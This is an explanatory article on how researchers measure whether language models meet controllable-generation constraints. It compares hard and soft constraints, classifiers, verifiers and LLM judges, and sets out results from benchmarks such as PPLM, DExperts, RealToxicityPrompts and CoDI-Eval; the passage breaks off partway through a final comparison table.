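# Testing whether instruction-following language models meet controllable-generation constraints

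## Controllable generation and its two kinds of constraint

Controllable text generation (CTG) is the task of producing text that must have one or more stated properties, such as a happy tone, a given topic, an exact length or a particular word. The text comes from a language model, a program that writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two demands on such text: it has to meet conditions set in advance, and it has to stay fluent, helpful and varied. In the survey's example, a person wants advice on growing tomatoes and gets the answer "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical. Testers therefore need to measure both constraint satisfaction, which is the share of outputs or individual constraints that pass a check, and response quality,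 which is how well the output does the user's task apart from the constraint.

Suppose a user asks for a cheerful message about travel, exactly 30 words long, containing the word "train". A constraint is a property that the output has to have, and this request carries four of them: a tone, a topic, a length and a keyword. A model might reply:

> Good morning! Our train leaves at nine, the sun is out, and by lunchtime we will be eating ice cream beside the sea. Pack your swimsuit and bring a book!

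A few lines of code can confirm that the message has 30 words and includes "train", but not that it meets the constraints on tone and topic. Most readers would call the message cheerful, though two careful readers could disagree about whether it is about travel or a day at the seaside.

Requirements on length or keywords are hard constraints. They concern the words or form of the text, so they can be checked with a rule. Tone and topic are soft constraints because they concern meaning or manner, and checking them takes judgement.

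These definitions sort constraints both by subject matter and by how they are checked, and the two usually agree. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CoDI-Eval test set, sorts constraints by subject matter, with vocabulary and syntax as hard constraints and semantics as soft ones. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how they are checked, calling a constraint hard if simple rules or code can verify it and soft if it needs semantic judgement. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) follows *VerIF*, and the sorting instructions in *IFDECORATOR* (2025) classify requirements only by whether a script or a pattern match can measure them. When the two ways of sorting disagree, the means of checking is the better guide because it determines what a reported score can mean.

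Earlier papers use "hard" and "soft" differently. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022) calls a constraint hard when the method must rule out every sentence that breaks it, and soft when a graded similarity to the constraint is enough. By that definition, "train" could be a soft constraint if the method only favored sentences related to trains. The terms there describe how strictly a method enforces a property, not how anyone checks the result.

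Evaluators have three ways to check whether a text meets a constraint. An attribute classifier is a trained model that labels the text's sentiment, topic or toxicity, often by producing a score that the evaluator compares with a cut-off. A verifier is a short program that checks a rule, for example by counting words. A judge, either a person or a large language model instructed to grade (an LLM judge), reads the text and decides whether it meets the constraint.

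It matters which tool goes with which constraint. Peng and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same instruction and had different methods pick the one that followed it better. Where the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and an LLM judge, QwQ-32B, 31.5%. Where it broke only soft constraints, code managed 13.2% and the judge 48.1%. (Figures below one half are odd for a choice between two. Presumably a method that passed both responses had not chosen between them, and so scored nothing.)

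### Cases near the line

Researchers have often turned topics, which look like soft constraints, into lists of words. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, justify this by suggesting that text containing a set of words related to a topic should revolve around that topic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, built a benchmark, COGNAC, on the same principle. One item asks a model to write about motor vehicles without talking about cars. The checker looks up everything that WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, lists under "car", and searches the output for those strings.

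A program can check a text against a word list, so "contains no word from this list" is a hard constraint. "Do not talk about cars" is still a soft one. A sentence about the old banger in the driveway violates it but passes the check if "banger" is missing from the list. The check can also flag a sentence that has nothing to do with cars. COGNAC's sample sentences under "motor vehicle" include one that defines a cruiser as a type of warship, because "cruiser" is on the list, presumably in the sense of a patrol car. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that such databases cannot capture every relevant item. Steering a model towards a word list does not guarantee that it stays on topic either. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), human annotators judged only 51.7% of texts from the best variant of PPLM, the paper's word-list method, to be on topic.

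"Write for a five-year-old" also has a ready-made rule. Readability formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid combine words per sentence with syllables per word, and "a reading-ease score above 90" is as hard a constraint as a word count. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 measures by their agreement with human judgements on five English datasets. LLM judges took the top places, with average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6, and Flesch-Kincaid averaged 11.8. Part of the reason is that people who rated an explanation as suitable for elementary school often pointed to its examples and analogies, which syllable counts don't measure. The LLM judges were imperfect too, and their best correlation with human ratings on any dataset was 0.73. Whether a five-year-old would understand a text therefore remains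 a matter of judgement. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) treats it that way, listing "understandable by a 5-year-old" among the constraints for which a language model could supply the labels.

A threshold on a toxicity score is the soft constraint most easily mistaken for a hard one, because the last step in checking it is a comparison of two numbers. In CoDI-Eval, a model passes on a given prompt only if none of its 20 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective API, an online service that rates text for toxicity. The score comes from a trained classifier, so the check depends on a judgement that a hard constraint doesn't need. Retraining the classifier can reverse the verdict on an unchanged text. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, after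 which nobody will be able to check a text against that threshold.

The constraint "about 100 words" is loosely worded but concerns only form. CoDI-Eval handles such requests by mapping each length label to a closed interval. If the evaluator chooses 90 to 110 words, a verifier can decide every case, and a text of 111 words fails. Choosing the interval takes judgement, but only once, before the evaluator sees any output, whereas deciding whether a tone is cheerful takes judgement for every new text. Anyone who disagrees with the interval can change it and count again.

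An everyday request can therefore become either kind of constraint, depending on what the evaluator counts as meeting it. Replacing the request with a rule makes scoring more consistent, but the score then measures compliance with the rule, and with the original request only as far as the two agree.

### Difficulty is a separate matter

A "hard" constraint is not necessarily difficult to meet. CoDI-Eval uses the same word counter to check whether a response has at least a certain number of words and whether it has exactly that number. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, met the first constraint 98% of the time and the second 6% of the time.

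Models meet soft constraints just as unevenly. The model that failed at exact lengths produced text on the requested topic 95.1% of the time, but GPT-4, a stronger model, did much worse at fitting explanations to their audience. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who did not know the intended level identified it correctly about half the time, compared with 79% of the time for answers that the researchers had collected from the web for a smaller set of 40 questions.

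*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, late 2026) tested 14 models in conversations of several turns. On average, the models met 90.6% of the items on a written grading list, such as keeping up a persona, and 37.5% of the constraints in a separate program-checked set. This gap does not establish that hard constraints are more difficult on the whole, because the two sets also ask for different things. The program-checked set includes demands that few users would make, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text, while the grading lists contain things people routinely ask for. The two sets also match the soft and hard categories only imperfectly, since programs decided about a fifth of the items on the grading lists.

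Results differ on *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a different mix of constraints. It has models write documents to an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. Every frontier model scored close to the maximum on emoji count, which a program checks, and on required content, which an LLM judge checks. Scores varied most on letter case, lists, tables and code snippets. For the much weaker GPT-5 nano, extra judged constraints lowered the score more than extra program-checked ones did, the reverse of what the *ComplexIF* averages would suggest. Difficulty also differs between people and models. Ashok and Póczos found that people easily come close to a perfect score on constraints such as "exactly 10 words", while the models they tested still had much room to improve.

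The kind of constraint does affect how far to trust a single verdict. A program returns the same verdict on the same text every time, but LLM judges can disagree. In *ComplexIF*, any two of the three LLM judges agreed on 94–96% of items. Each judge passed about 90% of items, so two judges would often have agreed by chance. After a correction for this, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

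### Where the constraint enters

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a text. Given the words "Write a cheerful message about travel", it may well produce a second writing exercise, because such a sentence could plausibly appear in a list of exercises. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language, and it will normally write the message. On CoDI-Eval, the base version of Meta's Llama 2 13B averaged 41.8% across the tasks, and the chat version averaged 69.6%. Some tasks are largely beyond a base model's ability. Ashok and Póczos give the example of writing a very short ironic story on a given theme, as opposed to continuing an existing story.

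Both kinds of model produce text in the same way, and one formula covers them. Let $X$ be the input, $c$ the constraint and $Y$ the output, a sequence of $n$ tokens. Chen, Xu and colleagues write the problem as

$$P(Y \mid X, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(Y_i \mid Y_{<i}, X, c)$$

$Y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $Y_{<i}$ is all the output tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the parameters the model learned in training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input, the constraint and what it has written so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of the step probabilities for its tokens. If a three-token output has step probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the model will produce it with probability 0.04. Conditioning on "exactly 30 words" should make 30-word messages more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them. A 31-word message can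 still have a substantial probability, so someone has to check $Y$ against $c$ afterwards.

In the older test format, prompt continuation, $X$ is an unfinished piece of text such as "The train to the coast" and $c$ is a label such as "positive" that does not appear in $X$. A base model that reads only $X$ supplies $P(Y \mid X)$, which does not depend on $c$. Applying $c$ therefore requires a control method, a technique other than asking, such as the interventions during writing that PPLM and the later DExperts used. In the newer format, $X$ is an instruction that includes $c$ in its wording, such as "Write a cheerful message about travel." The formula is then $P(Y \mid X)$, with a longer $X$ and no separate $c$.

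The position of $c$ and the kind of model are independent choices, though they have mostly changed together. *RealControlBench* (2026), for example, gives current models only the user's question and tries to produce properties such as all-lowercase text by steering, which means altering the model's internal representations while it writes.

When the constraint $c$ is separate from the input $X$, an experimenter can hold the input fixed, switch the constraint on and off, and attribute the difference in output to the control method. When $c$ is part of $X$, changing the constraint changes the input, and the model must understand the constraint before it can follow it. COGNAC, an early test of this sort, asked GPT-3 to continue a list of British citizens without mentioning any politician, and GPT-3 added Viscount Melbourne, a Prime Minister. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model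 misunderstood the instruction or understood it but failed to follow it, and Chen, Xu and colleagues concede that CoDI-Eval's scores don't separate these two kinds of failure.

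## How control was measured when models continued a prompt

Prompt continuation was the usual test of control until about 2022, typically with GPT-2 as the base model. Naming the desired property in the prompt had little effect on GPT-2's output. When *Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) put the word "positive" or "negative" in front of each prompt, a classifier found the requested sentiment in 52.24% of the continuations, compared with 49.24% without the word.

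### The procedure

PPLM, the word-list method from 2019, supplied the pattern for many later tests, some of which reused its prompts. Dathathri and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They chose short openings: 20 for topic, such as "The issue focused", and 15 for sentiment, such as "The chicken".
2. They built an attribute model for each target, which estimates how well a text fits it. For each of seven topics this was a word list. For sentiment it was a small classifier trained on movie reviews.
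3. They had GPT-2 continue each opening while PPLM steered. Before each new token, PPLM calculates which change to GPT-2's internal representation of the text so far would make the target more likely, and moves the representation that way in a few small steps. A second term keeps the predictions close to GPT-2's own, because text steered without it soon turns into nonsense.
4. They drew three continuations for every pairing of opening and target, since GPT-2 picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and a single text could succeed by luck. This gave 420 texts for topic and 90 for sentiment.
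5. They measured how well the texts fit the target, how fluent they were and how much they varied.

Step 3 rests on Bayes' rule. With $X$ as the opening, $c$ as the constraint and $Y$ as the continuation,

$$P(Y \mid X, c) \propto P(Y \mid X)\, P(c \mid X, Y)$$

GPT-2 supplies the first factor on the right and the attribute model supplies the second, so a new constraint doesn't require retraining GPT-2.

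Dathathri and colleagues ran four variants. B is plain GPT-2, sampled once. BR samples plain GPT-2 several times, discards repetitive texts, and keeps the one that the attribute model scores highest. BC steers GPT-2 and samples once, and BCR steers it and picks the best of several samples. Comparing the variants separates the effect of steering from that of choosing among samples. B also gives the default rate, which is how often a model's output meets the constraint when nobody has asked for it.

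### Accuracy, perplexity and distinct n-grams

Attribute accuracy is the share of continuations that a classifier labels with the target property. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier trained on a different set of movie reviews from the one used to train the steering classifier, so that PPLM was not evaluated with the same classifier that steered it. For topic, they used only human raters.

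Perplexity stands in for fluency. A second language model, $Q$, assigns a probability to each token of the continuation, and the evaluator computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log Q(Y_i \mid X, Y_{<i})\right)$$

If $Q$ gives the tokens of a three-token output probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 2.9, the same as for a random choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity counts as better, but it measures how predictable a text is, and repetitive text is very predictable. In the topic test, a simple baseline that raised the probability of every listed word produced the most repetitive output of any method, yet its perplexity of 32.05 was better than unsteered GPT-2's 39.85.

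Distinct-n measures diversity. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and

$$\text{Dist-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The phrase "the train and the sea and the train" has eight words, four of them different, so Dist-1 is 0.5. It has five different pairs of neighboring words, which divided by the eight words gives a Dist-2 of 0.63. The score tends to fall as the evaluator pools more text, because common words recur. Dathathri and colleagues note that CTRL, a rival model, scored higher partly because they drew only one sample from it per opening. Random words would also score close to the maximum, so distinct-n is of little use without a check on fluency.

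Nine human annotators compared texts in pairs, without knowing which variant had produced each text, and chose the one that fit the target better. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The annotators also rated every text for fluency from 1 to 5.

### Where the measures disagree

The table shows the sentiment results for the four variants and for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning (RL) to write positive text.

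| Method | Right sentiment, people | Right sentiment, classifier | Perplexity | Fluency, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (plain GPT-2) | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| BR (pick the best) | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| BC (steer) | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| BCR (steer and pick) | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| RL-tuned GPT-2 | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 3.31 |

Most of the gap in the top row probably arises because the classifier had only two labels, while people could also answer "neither". The classifier had to label even a neutral news report positive or negative, so about half of such texts will match any target by chance. People found the target sentiment in 34.8% of plain GPT-2's texts when the target was negative and in 3.7% when it was positive, an average of 19.3%. How much PPLM seems to achieve therefore depends on the measure. From B to BCR, the classifier score rises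 by 27 points and the human score by 54.

The RL-tuned model's ranking depends on the measure. It is level with BCR according to the classifier, but when people compared the two directly, BCR got 84.4% and the RL-tuned model 13.3%. The 13.3% is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives 26.7%. The lower figure may be the average of 26.7% and a zero for negative sentiment, which this model never attempted. Even 26.7% is far below 77.8%.

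Perplexity is no better as a guide to fluency. Steering alone barely changed it (41.8 against 42.1), but the human fluency rating fell by three quarters of a point. The RL-tuned model's perplexity was almost five times BCR's, yet people rated the two about equally fluent.

The human scores also depend on which outputs are compared. BCR's score fell from 73.7% to 61.1% when annotators compared it with a different baseline, although the openings and targets were the same. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) noticed the same effect in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, where raters judged a sentence largely against the others they saw beside it. Percentages from separate rounds of pairwise rating are therefore not comparable, even within one paper.

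Classifier scores for topic can also differ from human ratings. Yu and colleagues compared their method with GeDi, which reweights GPT-2's next-token probabilities using a smaller language model. On news topics, GeDi scored 91.61% on their classifier and their own method scored 64.80%, but human ratings of relevance were nearly equal, at 4.75 and 4.54 out of 5. This is partly because the classifier scored all 30 continuations of each prompt, while people saw only the one that looked most relevant. A method that succeeds two times in three will nearly always produce at least one good text in 30.

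### Prompts that pull the other way

An opening such as "The chicken" leaves a model free to continue in either direction. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) made the test harder by choosing prompts according to how GPT-2 continued them.

DExperts steers with two extra language models. For positive sentiment, the "expert" is a GPT-2 fine-tuned on positive movie reviews and the "anti-expert" is one fine-tuned on negative reviews. If $P$, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the next-token probabilities from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, DExperts samples from

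$$\tilde{P} \propto P \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. The paper uses 3.2, which multiplies a token's weight by about nine when the expert assigns it twice the probability that the anti-expert does. A negative $\alpha$ steers the continuation towards negative sentiment.

To make the prompts, Liu and colleagues cut sentences from web pages in half and kept 100,000 first halves that were 4 to 10 tokens long. GPT-2 Large continued each one 25 times, and a sentiment classifier labeled the continuations. The researchers called a prompt neutral if 12 or 13 of its continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if 24 or 25 were. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts and 2,500 each of the negative and positive ones. Each control method then generated 25 continuations per prompt, and the same classifier scored them. They ran PPLM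 on only a tenth of the prompts because it is so slow.

The table shows the share of positive continuations when each method was steering towards positive sentiment.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.68% | 8.72% | 142.11 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72% | 4.43% | 46.00 |
| GPT-2 trained further on positive web text | 77.24% | 14.17% | 30.52 |
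| Positive expert alone | 79.83% | 43.80% | 64.32 |
| GeDi | 86.01% | 26.80% | 58.41 |
| DExperts (large) | 94.46% | 36.42% | 45.83 |

Opposing prompts are a stricter test for two reasons. First, the success rate without any control is close to zero, compared with half on neutral prompts, so nearly every success is due to the control method. Second, the opening makes negative words likely, and the method has to overcome that while still continuing the sentence. A method with only a slight effect can therefore do well on neutral prompts but not on negative ones. Further training on positive text succeeds 77.24% of the time on neutral prompts but only 14.17% on negative ones. DExperts scores close to the maximum on neutral prompts but still fails on almost two thirds of the continuations of negative ones.

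GPT-2's figures in the table largely reflect how the prompts were chosen. It scored exactly zero over 62,500 continuations, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reported the same texts they had used to select the prompts. A prompt that leads to positive text 5% of the time would still produce 25 negative continuations in a row about 28% of the time, so it could easily land in the negative set. On fresh samples GPT-2 would probably score a little above zero, and the methods' true gains would be slightly smaller than the table implies. Reusing the texts can't account for a rise to 36%, but it could account for a good part of the anti-expert's 4.43%.

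Steering was easier in the other direction. On positive prompts, DExperts turned about 64% of continuations negative, and human raters preferred its negative continuations to those of GPT-2, PPLM and two other baselines in 62–78% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive opening is easier to turn negative than the reverse. They also asked raters which continuation followed more naturally from the prompt, which none of the automatic measures covered.

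### The trade-off between control and fluency

PPLM, DExperts and similar methods have an adjustable control strength, and raising it generally reduces fluency. Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple PPLM's usual strength for odd pairings such as a military text about a chicken. One result for the prompt "The pizza" and the topic of space described a restaurant with room for "two additional space spaces". The text contains many words from the topic's word list but has nothing to do with astronomy.

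Liu and colleagues plotted sentiment against perplexity for values of $\alpha$ between −3.4 and 3.4, on 1,000 neutral prompts. The points form a smooth curve that flattens towards the ends, where each further gain in sentiment comes with a larger loss of fluency. They chose $\alpha = 3.2$ because returns were diminishing there.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, published the figures for a similar curve. Their method, RAD, has a small model score each of the likeliest next tokens for how well it would serve the target, then raises the probability of the high scorers. A parameter $\beta$ sets the strength. These are the results for positive steering when RAD considers the 20 likeliest tokens:

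| $\beta$ | Positive on neutral prompts | Positive on negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.21% | 19.99% | 12.86 |
| 20 | 92.71% | 35.24% | 14.60 |
| 40 | 95.72% | 48.37% | 19.23 |
| 60 | 96.62% | 53.21% | 25.06 |

Increasing the strength from 10 to 20 adds 15 points on negative prompts and raises perplexity by less than 2 points. Increasing it from 40 to 60 adds 5 points and raises perplexity by almost 6. On neutral prompts, going from 20 to 60 adds only 4 points, so a test with neutral prompts alone would miss most of the improvement from the extra strength.

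A single accuracy figure therefore reflects one trade-off between accuracy and fluency, chosen by the researchers who report it. On negative prompts, the positive expert alone scores higher than DExperts, 43.80% to 36.42%, but its text is less fluent, with a perplexity of 64.32 against 45.83. To show that one method is better, an evaluator has to compare them at equal fluency or show that one method's curve of accuracy against fluency lies above the other's.

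Some drawbacks do not appear on such a curve. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 itself on labeled movie reviews, it had the highest sentiment accuracy in their study, 78.78%, and its perplexity of 55.60 was only slightly worse than PPLM's 54.03. But although the prompts had nothing to do with films, a classifier trained to recognize the source of a text gave the fine-tuned model's output a 92.24% probability of coming from the movie reviews, compared with 18.31% for plain GPT-2.

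### Scoring the worst of 25

An average is a poor measure of toxicity, since one vile reply in 25 is a failure however pleasant the others are. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, therefore scored the worst case. They collected 100,000 half-sentences from the web, had each model continue every one 25 times with up to 20 tokens, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Two numbers summarize the result:

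- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.7, the prompt counts as toxic and contributes 0.7 to the average of the maxima, even though its mean score is only 0.12.

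On non-toxic prompts, plain GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. Blocking a list of swearwords lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. PPLM did best, lowering it to 17%.

Both numbers rise with the number of samples, which makes PPLM's result hard to interpret. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt from it. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 would imply a chance of about 2.6% for each text and 23% for at least one in 10. Real prompts differ in risk, so GPT-2's figure for 10 samples lies between 23% and 48%. Part of PPLM's lead may therefore come from drawing fewer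 samples. Liu and colleagues later tested a larger GPT-2, listing 25 samples for every method, and found a toxicity probability of 51.8% with PPLM and 52.0% with no steering.

DExperts reduced the same number to 12.8%. The effect looks smaller in the human comparison, where raters found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The two findings are compatible because the raters saw continuations drawn at random, most of which are harmless with or without steering.

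### Weak points and attempted repairs

Some methods were trained using the same classifier that later evaluated them. Deng and Raffel note that two strong competitors, Quark and PPO, both of which train the language model further, used the sentiment evaluator during training. For toxicity, both trained on Perspective scores. Such training rewards any text the classifier scores highly, including text it misjudges, so one can't tell from the resulting score how much of the gain a reader would notice. Less direct overlap was also common. Liu and colleagues used their evaluation classifier to select the positive web text for one baseline, and they trained their own expert models on reviews from the same collection used to train the classifier.

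Another problem was that Perspective API's owners kept retraining it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that scoring the same models at different times led to different conclusions. When Deng and Raffel rescored earlier outputs in mid-2023, the toxicity probability for DExperts fell from 12.8% to 2.1%, although the method had not changed. Rescoring everything is the right fix, but it could not be applied to Quark and PPO because training against the newer version would have produced different models. Deng and Raffel therefore kept the published scores for those two.

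Perplexities copied from one paper to another have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues measured 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 on the toxicity prompts. Deng and Raffel, with the same scoring model, list 11.31 for unsteered GPT-2 but copy the earlier figure of 32.41 for DExperts. Relative to the baseline in each method's own paper, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and RAD, at $\beta = 50$, by 15%. That difference is much smaller than the one between their listed perplexities of 32.41 and 13.06.

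How far people agree with a classifier can also depend on the dataset. Li and colleagues studied style transfer, a related task in which a system rewrites a sentence to change its sentiment or style while keeping the content. They ranked seven systems by classifier score and by human ratings of the target style. The two rankings nearly matched for Yelp reviews (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement) and for image captions (0.98). For Amazon reviews the correlation was −0.04, because the classifier had learned which kinds of product usually get bad reviews. The system that people rated best on the Amazon reviews passed the classifier 48.0% of the time, while one they rated clearly worse passed 74.1% of the time. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only seven systems, but a researcher could not have told from the classifier scores alone which dataset to distrust.

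Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) designed *CTRLEval* to work without a specially trained classifier. The metric is reference-free, meaning it needs no example answer for comparison, and it turns each question about a text into a blank for a pretrained language model to fill. To check sentiment, it adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to the text and compares the probability of "good" with that of "bad", averaging over 72 wordings. To check coherence, it removes each sentence in turn and measures how probable that sentence is, given the others. A third score measures how well the opening and the continuation predict each other.

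Ke and colleagues tested CTRLEval on 1,320 texts from four control methods, each with five human ratings per question. Its correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, and was highest for relevance to the topic and 0.29 for relevance to the sentiment. The alternatives mostly did worse. For coherence, perplexity under GPT had a correlation with human ratings of 0.34 in the sentiment task and 0.15 in the topic task, compared with 0.44 and 0.24 for CTRLEval. A topic classifier with 91.54% accuracy on its own test set had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human ratings of relevance, compared with 0.40 for CTRLEval. These figures are for single texts, which are harder to rank than the system averages in Li and colleagues' study. Even so, CTRLEval improved on the existing metrics but could not replace human raters.

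## What changes when the constraint is written in the instruction

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers moved the constraint into the text the model reads, using a few fixed phrasings at first and thousands later.

### From control codes to instructions

COGNAC provides the most direct link between control codes and written instructions because Chen, Li and colleagues ran the same task with both. Every item has a topic, three example sentences and a category to avoid. An output passes if it mentions something that belongs to the topic and nothing that belongs to the forbidden category. In one version, the control method receives the topic and the category as control codes, bare labels such as "vehicle" and "car". In the other, it receives a written instruction and has to work out both from the wording. Students wrote nine templates for these instructions, and GPT-3 paraphrases edited by people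 brought the total to 35. The final test used 29 templates that were new to the method.

The researchers' own method, CognacGen, has GPT-2 XL list examples of the topic and of the forbidden category, then makes the topic words more likely and the forbidden words less likely. For constraints written as instructions, they trained an add-on that produces the lists from the whole instruction. On the WordNet items of the development set, CognacGen passed 36.2% of the time with control codes and 33.7% on average over three instruction templates. On items about people, built from the fact database Wikidata, it passed 35.8% of the time with control codes and 20.5% with the templates.

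Much of the Wikidata loss came from the layout of the instruction. CognacGen passed 32.6% of the time when the topic came before the example sentences and the constraint after them, but 11.4% when both came after. On WordNet, putting both after the examples worked best of the three layouts, at 36.6%.

A year later, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, turned many more kinds of constraint into instructions. To build training data for their method, InstructCTG, they took sentences from a web corpus, used classifiers and simple programs to find constraints that each sentence already met, and put a matching instruction in front. For example, a sentence about Simpson's prosecutors got an instruction to use "Simpson", "information", "prosecutor" and either "ignore" or "overlook", but not "message". They then fine-tuned T0-11B, a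 model already trained on instructions, on a million such pairs for each of five kinds of constraint.

Writing constraints in ordinary language helped most when they were new to the model. On held-out styles (humor and politeness), InstructCTG succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a version trained without turning the constraints into sentences. Training with several templates instead of one added less than a point. Wording may still matter, because Zhou and colleagues wrote both the training templates and the test instructions, and a user might phrase the request in a way that resembles neither.

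### How CoDI-Eval varies the wording

Chen, Xu and colleagues built CoDI-Eval to deal with this weakness. They produced the instructions as follows:

1. They wrote 20 seed instructions by hand for each task, with a placeholder such as {sentiment} where the constraint would go.
2. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo eight seeds at a time and had it write new ones, until each task had 100.
3. They drew an instruction at random and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite it. Half the time they named a common style, such as formal, concise or casual. A fifth of the time they named a stranger one, such as poetic, sarcastic or jargon-filled. In the remaining cases the model could rewrite as it liked. The rewrites went back into the pool, so a later round could rewrite them again.
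4. They discarded instructions that shared nearly all their words with another, and balanced the number for each attribute.
5. They kept 1,000 instructions for each of five tasks: sentiment, topic, sentiment and topic together, length, and keywords.

The researchers skipped most of this for the toxicity task. They paired 203 half-sentences that tend to lead to toxic continuations with 20 ways of asking for a continuation, to make 4,060 instructions.

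These four wordings all request positive sentiment:

- "Generate something with a strong feeling of positivity"
- "I need some positive text, please"
- "What kind of text embodies positive sentiment? Write it."
- "Produce text that expresses positivity in its sentiment"

"I need some positive text, please" rewrites the wording above it but drops the word "strong". This is harmless because the classifier only checks for positive sentiment. With length, a small change can matter. In one worked example that the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, "no longer than" a number of words becomes "less than" that number. The rewritten instruction rules out a text of exactly that length, but the checker accepts it. Such errors seem rare. People examined 600 of the finished instructions, 100 per task, and judged 98.7% valid, so about eight were faulty.

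Chen, Xu and colleagues measured the diversity of instructions with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. When they compared instructions by short runs of words, the scores were 144.76 for CoDI-Eval, 26.62 for an earlier set of constraint instructions, and 180.02 for ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When they used BERT, a language model that represents meaning more than exact wording, the scores were 1.75, 1.13 and 1.84, in the same order. CoDI-Eval's wording is therefore almost as varied as that of real users. Real users may still phrase constraints differently, since few write sarcastic or jargon-filled requests for a 50-word text.

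### The overall scores

A model's CoDI-Eval score is its average accuracy over the six tasks, with each task counting equally. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later ran newer models on the benchmark and fine-tuned some of them for it.

| Model | Average accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 35.98% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
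| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 73.11% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.5% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 84.82% | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.66% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 80.30% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 81.90% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 83.10% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 85.32% | Zhu and colleagues |

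All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In that time, open models nearly caught up with closed ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama from the year before. The top scores hardly changed, and GPT-4o scored slightly below GPT-4.

Small gaps in the table mean little. Chen, Xu and colleagues repeated some runs with a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0, which makes a model pick its most likely tokens more consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 80.5% to 77.96% and LLaMA2-13B-chat rose from 69.61% to 72.39%, which narrowed the gap between them from 10.9 points to 5.6. The two papers also collected their toxicity scores from Perspective API at different times, and the API's scoring changed over time.

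### Testing models instead of methods

Moving the constraint into the instruction changed several other things about the tests.

| | Prompt continuation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compare | Control methods on one base model | Models |
| Access they need | Token probabilities or the model's internals | Text in, text out |
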